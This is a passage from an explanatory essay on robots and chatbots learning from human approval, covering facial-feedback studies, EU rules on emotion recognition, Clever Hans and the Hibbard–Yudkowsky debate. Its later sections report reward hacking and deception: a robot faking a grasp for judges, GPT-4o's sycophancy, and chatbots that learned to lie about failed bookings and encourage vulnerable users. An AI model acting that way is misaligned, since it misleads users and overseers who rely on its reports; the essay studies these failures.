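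PREC first learns how movements unfold from everyone's recordings, without using the ratings. It then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's "good" and "bad" labels and retraining each group's model, mainly on its current members' labels. Labels from users in other groups also count a little, so that a small group's model isn't trained on only a handful of labels.

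To see how the assignment works, suppose that group A's model gives a probability of 0.8 to each label a new user has provided, and group B's model gives 0.4. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs in group A after three labels is

0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.4³) = 0.512 ÷ 0.576 ≈ 89 per cent

After five labels it is 97 per cent. So a few labels can be enough to place someone in an existing group, although they would be far too few to learn that person's tastes from scratch.

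The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking bodies with 30 simulated users, each of whom rated 50 or 100 short clips. The users differed in how much weight they gave to three qualities, such as steadiness, regular steps and saving energy. With error-free labels, policies for three or five groups of users satisfied them better than one policy shared by all 30 or a separate policy for each. This held for the average user and for the least satisfied 30 per cent, and it largely held when the researchers corrupted 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. Individual policies might do as well if users gave more feedback.

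This is good evidence that sharing feedback between similar users helps when each user gives little of it. It is weaker evidence about real households, because a program generated all the ratings from fixed tastes, while real people raise their standards, get bored and react to each other. The labels were also explicit, so PREC would still need a way to interpret a frown as a "bad" label.

A more basic problem arises when people with different tastes share a robot. PREC can give one person a cautious leg support and another a fast one, but a family at one table has a single robot. Suppose that clearing the plates at once would give three people satisfaction levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, while waiting would give each of them 0.6. Clearing at once has the higher average (0.67 against 0.60), but waiting is better for the least satisfied person and has the higher geometric mean (0.60 against 0.55),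 which penalises inequality. Kim, Lee and colleagues report the average, the minimum and the geometric mean. Observing more smiles would measure each person's satisfaction more precisely, but would not determine which of the three measures the robot should maximise.

### What a bystander cannot see

Most of the videos in these experiments showed obvious mishaps, such as a robot falling over during a game of football. People's faces may show little reaction to subtler mistakes. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), a robot head explained recipes to 40 people over 240 conversations. It sometimes interrupted, made an irrelevant comment, or said too much or too little. After replying to each remark, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake.

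The best network did no better than chance at detecting from people's faces which remarks those people had flagged. A network of the same design did much better on short clips of people with exaggerated looks of confusion, so the method could recognise a clear expression. The researchers also showed 20 of the exchanges, without sound, to 17 human judges. The judges were right 56 per cent of the time on average, less than the 70 per cent they would have scored by calling every exchange faultless, and they did not agree with each other.

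Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The button may have contributed, since someone about to report a mistake has less reason to frown at it. The participants also probably expected errors, and the errors did them no harm. The coffee robot's customers, by contrast, visibly reacted to almost every error. They were waiting for a drink, and a missing cup is easy to see.

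The same paper describes earlier work with similar findings. A detector that used head and shoulder movements could pick up a robot's technical failures, but did worse when the robot broke a social rule or the users were unfamiliar. A comparison of an assembly task and a negotiation suggested that non-verbal signs of emotion carry over between tasks better than what people say. This fits EMPATHIC's partial success with the recycling robot. A grimace can mean much the same in two tasks, but it contains less information than a comment like "wrong capsule", which makes sense in only one.

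Some consequences of a robot's actions are ones the people present can't see, so their approval can't reflect them. Suppose the robot cuts raw chicken and then either disinfects the chopping board or just wipes it, and the board looks equally clean either way. A person who sees only the board will smile equally often in both cases. In the earlier calculation, the ratio of the two smiling rates is then 1, so the odds stay the same however many smiles the robot observes.

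If someone falls ill the next day, the difference becomes visible, but far too late. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds, as the one trained with COACH did, takes about 2.6 million actions in 24 hours. No eligibility trace could identify the use of the chopping board among them. The family would have to work out the cause and explain it to the robot, which would be much more useful than showing disapproval.

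People can also misunderstand an action they see clearly. According to Stiber and colleagues, some of the coffee robot's customers treated three of its deliberate actions as errors. One was taking two cups instead of one, which the designers intended to protect customers from the heat of the coffee. A robot that learned from these customers' disapproval might have started to serve hot coffee in a single cup. Some customers also caused errors by trying to help in ways the robot could not recognise. They did not realise their mistake and blamed the robot.

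Relying on experts would solve some of these problems. A nurse may notice that a robot has put two incompatible medicines on a tray even if the patient does not. But a robot that depends on the few people who understand its task can no longer learn from whoever happens to be nearby.

### Learning when nobody is watching

A household robot will also do much of its work while its owners are busy or out. Even the coffee robot's customers, who had come to see something new, used their phones in 38 per cent of sessions while nothing was going wrong. They filmed the robot in 44 per cent, which suggests that many were watching it as a novelty more than supervising it. Most of the customers who came back stopped filming.

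Some people also stopped paying attention when the robot made repeated mistakes. In six of the 13 sessions where it made more than one error, people began to look at their phones, read the consent forms or walk off. In nine, someone stepped in to help, so failure did not always reduce guidance. But a robot that performs badly may lose part of its audience when it most needs correction.

*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) presents a method for robots whose supervisors are only sometimes present. It combines a programmed reward with policy shaping like that used in Advise, which treats feedback as votes on whether an action was right. While someone is watching, the robot spends half its time trying actions the person has not yet seen in that situation, and otherwise prefers actions that have received more praise than blame. When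 left alone, it keeps to the praised actions. If there are none, it uses ordinary policy shaping.

The robot had to push a cup to a marked place at the edge of a table without knocking it off. In simulation, when an artificial supervisor watched 20 of the 100 attempts, in two sessions of ten, the robot's total reward was 44 per cent higher than with ordinary policy shaping. The advantage fell to 26 per cent when the supervisor watched half the time and to 6 per cent when it watched throughout. This pattern would be expected if the benefit came from making good use of scarce attention.

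The researchers then ran an experiment with a real robot arm and 14 people, four of whom they excluded because of robot or human error. Each person gave feedback with "good" and "bad" buttons for ten attempts, sat behind a curtain for five, returned for four and left the robot alone for the last. The new method earned slightly more reward, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.787). When the researchers continued each robot's training in simulation for another 130 attempts, the gap grew but was still not statistically significant (p = 0.085). With only ten people divided between two methods, the experiment could have been too small to detect a real advantage.

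The idea seems sound for a robot that handles glasses, which should experiment while someone can stop it and use what it has already learned when they leave. But the robot in the experiment did not have to detect attention, because the researchers had set the schedule in advance. A household robot would have to distinguish an owner who is supervising it from one who is looking past it at the television. It would also need a safer fallback, such as stopping until someone returns, for when nobody has approved anything.

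Old approval also goes out of date as people's standards rise, and a robot that relies on it while alone has nobody there to correct its mistakes. Its owner might come home and find the bowls in the wrong place, but she could correct the robot only if she worked out how they got there.

### Permission to watch

A robot that learns from faces has to film people, and some will refuse. The coffee robot's designers taped a line on the floor, put up signs and kept recordings only of people who had given written consent. This was reasonable for an experiment, but it meant the robot learned about people who were willing to be filmed, who may be more curious or more expressive than those who stayed behind the line. In a home, the camera would also film children, visitors and repair workers.

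People who know that a robot is reading their reactions can change what they show. The museum visitors' faces became easier to read when researchers told them that the program would learn from their expressions. This is useful if people exaggerate reactions they really have, but they are then teaching deliberately instead of giving an implicit signal, and that takes effort.

Averaging also gives people who disagree a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one person wants the robot to wait 4 minutes before clearing the table, another wants it to wait 8, and the robot takes the average of what they seem to want. If both are honest, it waits 6 minutes. If the first person acts impatient enough to seem to want no wait at all, the robot waits 4 minutes, the time he wanted. With three people, the robot could remove the incentive to exaggerate by using the middle value instead of the average. But it would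 then need to know each person's preferred time, which a scowl doesn't reveal.

EU law further limits the cues available to robots. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, forbids companies to sell or use AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 limits this exception to systems intended strictly for those purposes, such as therapy. The article has no exception for people who consent.

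The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, none had announced any action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment adopted on 8 July 2026, added other prohibited practices but left this one unchanged. Where the ban doesn't apply, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk, and the main obligations for such systems will apply from 2 December 2027.

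HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines apply the ban to emotions inferred from voices, posture and movement as well as faces. A commercial version of Tega, the robot tutor that earned rewards for children's cheerful expressions, would therefore probably be illegal in a European school. A factory robot that stopped when a worker looked frightened might qualify for the safety exception, but one that used workers' smiles to learn how they liked their parts arranged would not.

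A robot in a school or workplace could see many people react to the same task every day, so the ban removes some of the richest sources of implicit feedback. It may also complicate matters in places that seem exempt, such as a shopping centre, where a robot may be allowed to read customers' expressions but not those of the shop assistant beside them, who is at work. Robots in all these places can still learn from buttons, ratings and spoken corrections, which do not require them to infer anyone's emotions.

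## What goes wrong when a capable system seeks approval?

Even a robot that reads every face perfectly might learn to get people's approval instead of learning to do its job. A horse in Germany did something similar in the early 1900s.

### The horse that read its audience

Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, spent years training a horse called Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof, using carrots as a reward. Hans appeared to add, read, count and know the calendar, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* (1911) that the horse could do none of these things. Pfungst compared tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which the questioner did not.

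| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping a number shown on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

To test sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number in Hans's ear, so neither of them knew the total. Hans also needed to see the questioner. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner, but only twice in 35 attempts when he could not.

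Pfungst found the explanation by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without meaning to. To test the explanation, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

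Nobody was cheating, and Hans got his carrots for correct answers. But he could earn as many by reading the questioner as by doing arithmetic, and reading the questioner was much easier for a horse. A household robot could learn to do the same by reaching slowly towards each glass and pulling back whenever its owner tensed. That would be polite at dinner, but the robot would not know which glasses to take once she left the room. The owner could expose the problem with a version of Pfungst's test, by letting the robot clear the table alone and then inspecting the result.

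### Approval as evidence and approval as the goal

A more capable learner than Hans could influence its audience as well as read it. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it uses approval. A robot can treat a smile as evidence of what the person wants, or it can make smiles the goal and try to maximise them. The two kinds of robot behave alike as long as doing the job well is the only way to get a smile.

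Suppose the robot breaks a vase while its owner is out. She will frown (−1) if it leaves the pieces on the table, but smile at the tidy room (+1) if it hides them at the bottom of the bin, so a robot that maximises smiles will hide them.

A robot that uses smiles as evidence has to estimate what she would want. Suppose its experience so far makes it 95 per cent sure that she wants to know about damage. Telling her has a value of 4 if she does and −1 if she does not, so the expected value of telling her is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 1 = 3.75, compared with 0 for hiding the pieces. Her smile at the tidy room would not change the 95 per cent estimate, because she would smile whether or not she wanted to know. The robot therefore leaves the pieces on the table.

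### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed making human happiness the goal of intelligent machines. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws such as Isaac Asimov's rule against injuring humans are too ambiguous to control a machine much more intelligent than people, and he wanted to give such machines values to learn from instead. Engineers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate emotions, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness.

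Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might be rewarded for causing the deaths of unhappy people. For example, if three people rate their happiness at 9, 9 and 3, the average is 7, but it rises to 9 if the third person dies. He suggested that the machine should value each person, as a mother loves each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter. He asked whether a neural network trained to recognise smiles would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same category as a smiling human face and, if so, whether a superintelligent machine would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes the passage.

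Hibbard objected that such a machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet not intelligent enough to tell a smiley-face from a person. In an email of 5 June 2006, he added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could make it better than people at recognising human expressions. He also pointed to a revised design from 2004, in which the machine would keep updating its idea of human happiness, guided by people's agreement.

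Yudkowsky argued in his answer the next day that an AI is its code, so it does not look that code over and hand it back if it fails to match the programmers' intentions. While the AI is too weak to make molecular smiley-faces, nobody has reason to teach it that they don't count as smiles. Once it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles will far outweigh people's frowns.

Yudkowsky developed the argument in a later essay, *Magical Categories*. Suppose training images of human smiles are labelled positive, and images of frowns, cats and a car are labelled negative. A rule that counts molecular smiley-faces as smiles fits every training image, and so does a rule that excludes them. The number of possible rules is enormous, because a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms and each rule divides those forms into smiles and non-smiles differently. The examples alone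 cannot determine which rule the programmers had in mind.

He then supposed that Hibbard had a perfect smile recogniser. The machine would seem to work well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire their faces into permanent smiles.

### Where each argument holds

Hibbard was right that a superintelligent machine could tell a smiley-face from a person, but that ability does not determine which of them earns a reward. A salesman can tell a real order from a fake one and still collect commission on both. The 2001 design is especially vulnerable because its recogniser comes from relatively simple machines, while a much more capable machine looks for ways to satisfy it. Hibbard's 2006 reply assumed a far better recogniser.

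Yudkowsky's argument about the number of rules shows that a rule consistent with the training images could lead a machine to fill the galaxy with tiny smiles, but it doesn't show that a machine would learn that rule. As he acknowledges, every learning method favours some rules over others, and a machine trained on voices and bodies as well as faces might well learn a rule that excludes smiley-faces.

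His objection to the perfect recogniser is stronger because it doesn't depend on any error in recognising smiles, but it needs two other assumptions. First, the machine must pursue the signal itself, even by means it never used in training, rather than continue the habits it learned there. Second, it must be able to get the signal more easily by changing people than by serving them. The second assumption is false of a robot that can only carry plates, but it becomes more plausible as a machine gains other abilities.

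Hibbard eventually accepted a version of this objection. By 2008 he wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that such a machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He still rejected the claim about smiley-faces, but called it moot.

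### A hand in front of the camera

Much weaker machines have already found ways to win approval without doing the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an experiment with the AI company DeepMind in which a person watched pairs of video clips and chose the better clip. A program looked for the reward function that best explained these choices, then trained a simulated robot to maximise it. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. Its backflip was more elegant than one trained with a reward function that the researchers had spent two hours writing.

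Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were holding the object. The robot did not need a concept of deception to do this, because training reinforced whatever the judges preferred, and a false grasp looked real from that angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help judges estimate depth, but this corrected only an error they already knew the judges were making.

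### How a small bias becomes a habit

Chatbots receive far more feedback than robots, so they are a larger test of what happens when a system learns from approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

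OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI does not separate the effects of these changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

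OpenAI had tested the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. Such trials measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to earn them through flattery would do well in the test that should have caught the flattery.

People do tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to earlier research summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training can strengthen this bias. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Suppose they choose a flattering answer over an honest one 55 per cent of the time. A standard model of such choices, called Bradley–Terry, converts this into a difference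 in reward of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.2. In an idealised form of the training that follows,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The number β (beta) sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. If the chatbot gave the two answers equally often at first, its odds of giving the flattering one after training are (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(1/β). With β at 1, the chatbot flatters people 55 per cent of the time, the same rate at which they preferred the flattering answer. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and it flatters them 88 per cent of the time.

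In this example, the chatbot ends up far more flattering than people asked for, even though the reward captures their preferences exactly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* likewise traces the problem to people's preferences rather than to errors in modelling them. This is a milder version of Yudkowsky's objection to the perfect smile recogniser, because measuring approval accurately does not help when people approve of the wrong thing.

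### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Researchers at Meta measured some of these effects in a live test (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They trained a program on a million examples to predict which of the Meta chatbot's replies would receive a heart, a reaction that people can add to a reply. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the program's predictions correlated closely (0.95) with the actual changes in the rate of hearts.

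They then trained three new versions, each with a reward weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In a randomised test with at least a million prompts for each version, the second received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the first, and the third received 28 per cent more.

Offline scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions that learned from hearts, and helpfulness fell further in the third. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly". When training overemphasized hearts, the chatbot also produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". These lines probably worked because people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly.

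Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. If the first version was close to that average, a 28 per cent increase is about one extra heart per 3,600 messages. That gain came from changing the chatbot's manner towards every user.

The test is strong evidence that training on predicted approval can increase real approval, but much weaker evidence that users were better off. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot in the following week, though people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

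### Learning whom to deceive

A high average approval rating can also hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users described temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

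In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The short-sighted learning that protects a robot from positive reward cycles would not have prevented this lie, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns and the lie was rewarded immediately.

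The researchers decided what their simulated users would approve of, so the experiments cannot show how many real people reward bad advice. They do show that a chatbot can learn during training to identify such users even when they are rare. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often found no change in the trained chatbots, because the harmful behaviour depended on who was asking. A household robot could similarly learn to wash dishes carelessly for a grandfather who always thanks it and carefully for a daughter who checks the plates.

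### Treating approval as evidence

The robot that broke the vase was honest because it knew that its owner's smile at a tidy room did not show whether the owner wanted to hear about the damage. To apply this remedy generally, a robot needs a good model of what people can see and how they react.

The system that produced the false grasp already treated people's choices as evidence of an unknown goal, but it failed because it did not account for what they could see. Suppose that, from a bad camera angle, judges approve of 90 per cent of real grasps and 90 per cent of false ones. Their approval then does not change the odds that a grasp is real. If a better view lowers their approval of false grasps to 10 per cent and leaves their approval of real ones unchanged, each approval multiplies those odds by nine. A robot that accounted for this would have a reason to move its hand out of the way,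 because it would learn more from a judge who could see the grasp clearly.

This is the only remedy that removes the robot's reason to manufacture smiles. But a robot with a wrong model of people can still become confident in a wrong conclusion, like the robot whose family laughed when it dropped forks. The robot also has to stay uncertain about what its owner wants, because once it is sure, it will treat her later objections as noise.

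### Waiting for the consequences

A designer could instead ask people for their judgement after they have seen the outcome. A traveller who gave the chatbot a thumbs-up for a false booking would want to withdraw that rating after discovering the error at the airport. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the withdrawn update, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and will give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

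Waiting to rate a chatbot helps only if people wait until the harm appears. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful, decided, and then rated the rest of the conversation. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and could give higher ratings before the harm appeared, so the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but many real habits are pleasant at first and harmful later.

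Longer delays bring other difficulties. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether someone keeps using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from its replies. For a robot, a long delay also makes credit assignment harder, as in the example of the contaminated chopping board. A capable machine would also have more time to influence the person who will eventually judge it. Hibbard's earlier change from momentary happiness to long-term satisfaction did not remove the machine's reason to modify people.

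### Adding other signals

A second signal helps if it detects what approval misses. Han and colleagues noticed that their predictor sometimes gave chatbots low scores for rightly refusing a request, because users seldom reward a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. The correction was incomplete, since safety scores still fell. The GPT-4o update shows the opposite risk, that adding approval can weaken a signal that was working.

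Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by remarking on the weather at their destination, and the filter often failed to flag this as harmful. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour was even less effective. In the setting with the tempted users, it did little to reduce the harm even when such examples made up three quarters of the training data, yet it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests.

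How a designer combines the signals matters too. If a household robot gains 1 point for each smile and loses 3 for each broken glass, four smiles outweigh a breakage. A strict limit on breakages would prevent that trade, but somebody has to set it, just as somebody had to define success for the mall robot.

### Limiting how hard the system tries

Designers can also stop training early or penalise a system for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the example of the flattering answer, raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces flattery from 88 to 60 per cent. The penalty also holds back useful learning. If people prefer a clear answer to a muddled one 60 per cent of the time, the chatbot will give the clear one 98 per cent of the time with β at 0.1, but only 69 per cent with β at 0.5.

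Han and colleagues' second version was a compromise of this kind. The third version gained about three times as many extra hearts but lost more helpfulness. In other cases a limit may have to be very tight, because Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

A designer cannot use approval to decide where to set the limit, because approval can keep rising while the behaviour gets worse. Han and colleagues could see the harm that came with the extra hearts only because they also scored helpfulness and safety. A household robot's owner would need a separate check, such as looking in the bin for pieces of the vase.

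## How does approval compare with other ways of guiding a robot?

An owner who has to search the bin for pieces of a vase could use that time to tell the robot what to do with breakages. People can also guide a robot by showing it the job, moving its arm or choosing the better of two attempts, and a computer model can judge its work from video. If the robot that clears the table must also load the dishwasher, it has to learn how to hold a wet plate, which items to leave out, such as the wooden board, and that this family likes its mugs in a row.

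### What each source tells the robot

| Source | What it tells the robot | What it costs the person | What it leaves out or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | How to hold a plate and where to put it | Loading the machine by remote control, many times | How to recover from mistakes the demonstrator never made |
| Physical correction | That a movement was wrong, and a better one | Watching closely and stepping in on time | The reason for the correction |
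| Choice between two attempts | Which load is better | Looking at both | How much better, and why |
| Spoken instruction | A rule, such as "no wood" | Thinking of the rule in time | Physical detail, such as how hard to grip |
| Automatic judge | How far the job has got | Almost nothing per attempt | Setbacks, hidden objects and unstated tastes |
| Approval | That the person liked or disliked something | Anything from nothing to a button press | What to do instead |

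Ways of guiding a robot differ greatly in how much information they provide at once. Suppose a rack has 30 slots in a row and only one fits an awkward serving dish. If the owner guides the dish into its slot, one correction is enough. If she tells the robot which of two slots is nearer the right one, it can rule out about half the remaining slots each time and will need about five answers. If she only smiles or frowns at each slot it tries, it will need 15.5 tries on average, even if it reads every expression correctly. Approval compares better for skills that people can recognise but cannot perform or describe.

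Most robots start by learning from demonstrations, but a robot that only copies people tends to drift from what they showed it. If it grips a plate slightly lower than any demonstrator did, its next movement starts from an unfamiliar position and may be worse. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reports that with demonstrations alone, it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

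Corrections help because they begin where the robot has gone wrong. But they require someone to pay attention, and that person may not know whether the effort is worthwhile. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot learned nothing from its teachers, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness convinced them that it was learning. The teachers kept adjusting their timing and exaggerating their demonstrations for no benefit.

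Spoken instructions are easy to give and can cover cases that have not come up yet, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that language can leave the physical details of a task unspecified, especially when the task is long. "Load the dishwasher carefully" leaves out how firmly to hold a wine glass. A picture of a well-loaded rack would give more detail, but the robot might have trouble with a different rack or camera angle.

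### How leading robots learn now

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence combined several of these sources to teach robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The model, also called π∗0.6, takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The company first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, and then on demonstrations of the particular job. As the robot practised the job afterwards, experts took over some attempts by remote control to correct mistakes, and people labelled each attempt a success or a failure.

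Those labels determine the reward. Every step costs the robot 1 point, and a failed attempt costs a large extra penalty. For an attempt that will succeed, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps still to go, and a second model learns to predict this value from the images. Suppose it predicts that loading the dishwasher will take another 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 70. The advantage of those ten steps is

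−10 + (−70) − (−100) = +20

because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If it fumbles a plate and the second prediction is 95, the advantage is −5. The program marks each action as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. It then trains the robot on all of the actions and asks it to produce positive ones. COACH assumed that people express the advantage of each action in their feedback, whereas here a model estimates it from one human verdict per attempt.

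For box assembly, the researchers ran two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an expert could intervene. By the end, the robot completed about twice as many boxes an hour as before. Practice also roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest jobs, and afterwards the robot succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on every job except a mixed load of laundry.

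In another test, an attempt to fold a T-shirt counted as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing upwards. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met this standard 97 per cent of the time, without any corrections or new demonstrations. This is strong evidence that human verdicts can refine a skill a robot has already learned from demonstrations. But these verdicts were explicit judgements against a fixed standard, so the test is much weaker evidence that robots can learn from smiles.

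Amin and colleagues say corrections are useful mainly for large mistakes. Taking over from the robot is disruptive, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. Amin and colleagues also consider the need for human labels a limitation of their system.

### Replacing the person who gives the verdict

A reward model built on a vision-language model could do that labelling. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained one on more than a million recordings, including human videos and attempts by 21 kinds of robot. Successful recordings are easy to label, because the researchers can treat a robot halfway through the video as halfway through the job. Failed attempts are harder to label, since nobody can say what percentage of the job a robot has done if it has loaded half the plates and broken a glass.

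Robometer therefore also learns from pairs of recordings in which one shows the task done better. To make some of the worse recordings, the researchers ran part of a successful video backwards or paired a video with the wrong instruction. None of this required new human judgements. Across several kinds of robot learning, success rates with Robometer were 2.4 to 4.5 times as high as with the best rival method.

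*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with a person. A robot arm practised moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. In one condition, a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure. In the other two, a model watched the video and scored the attempt from 1 to 5. One model was the researchers' own RoboReward, and the other was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained to reason about robots.

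| Source of reward | Success at moving the toy | Success at opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the person's lead over RoboReward is uncertain, but the lead over Gemini is too large to dismiss. On a separate test of 2,831 examples, RoboReward's scores were off by 0.67 points on average and Gemini's by 0.91. The person gave less detailed feedback than either model but still taught the robot best, which suggests that accuracy mattered more than detail.

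### How often are automatic judges right?

The most recent comparison, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers much newer models. It tested 27 automatic judges on 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. The judges were best at assessing finished work. When shown several attempts at a task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and two other models gave the most complete attempt the highest score at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. A robot that had loaded the dishwasher ten times could use such a judge to pick out good attempts to learn from.

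They were much worse at noticing when a robot undid its own progress. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 36 per cent of setbacks when it compared two images at a time, and only a third of the setbacks it reported were real. When it saw the images in sequence, 74 per cent of the setbacks it reported were real, but it detected only 24 per cent of all setbacks. The published figures imply that about one change in ten was a setback. A program that always reported progress would therefore be right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 86.5 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol on pairs of images, but it would detect no setbacks.

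In one video, a robot that was supposed to put books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over. Of the nine judges whose scores the researchers plotted, five lowered their score when the shelf fell, and two ended with a higher score than before. Mistakes that resemble success are even harder to detect. For example, a plate placed neatly in the wrong rack looks like progress unless the judge checks the instruction. Even the specialised judges that were best at detecting wrong placements caught no more than half of them.

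More than a third of the single-camera views hid some or all of the evidence needed to judge the task, and a dishwasher's racks would often hide it too. None of the judges could report that the evidence was hidden. Most of the judges that compared pairs of images still reported progress when a view showed nothing relevant. The false grasp fooled human judges in a similar way. Extra cameras helped the judges that could process each view separately.

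A robot that practises against an imperfect judge can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite results from the CriticHack benchmark showing that training a robot against a fixed reward model can increase both its successes and the number of times it handles the wrong object. The dishwasher robot might load more plates and also more wooden boards. So an automatic judge replaces the family's approval with a score that the robot can pursue in the same way.

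### Learning from the timing of a correction

Part of the case for approval is that it uses information people provide anyway, but corrections also contain information that robots usually ignore. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) examined what a robot could learn from when someone steps in. They used 3,585 corrections from an earlier experiment in which 120 people supervised a robot arm that put shaped blocks into coloured holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could take hold of it at any time. Participants believed that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but its movements followed a fixed plan.

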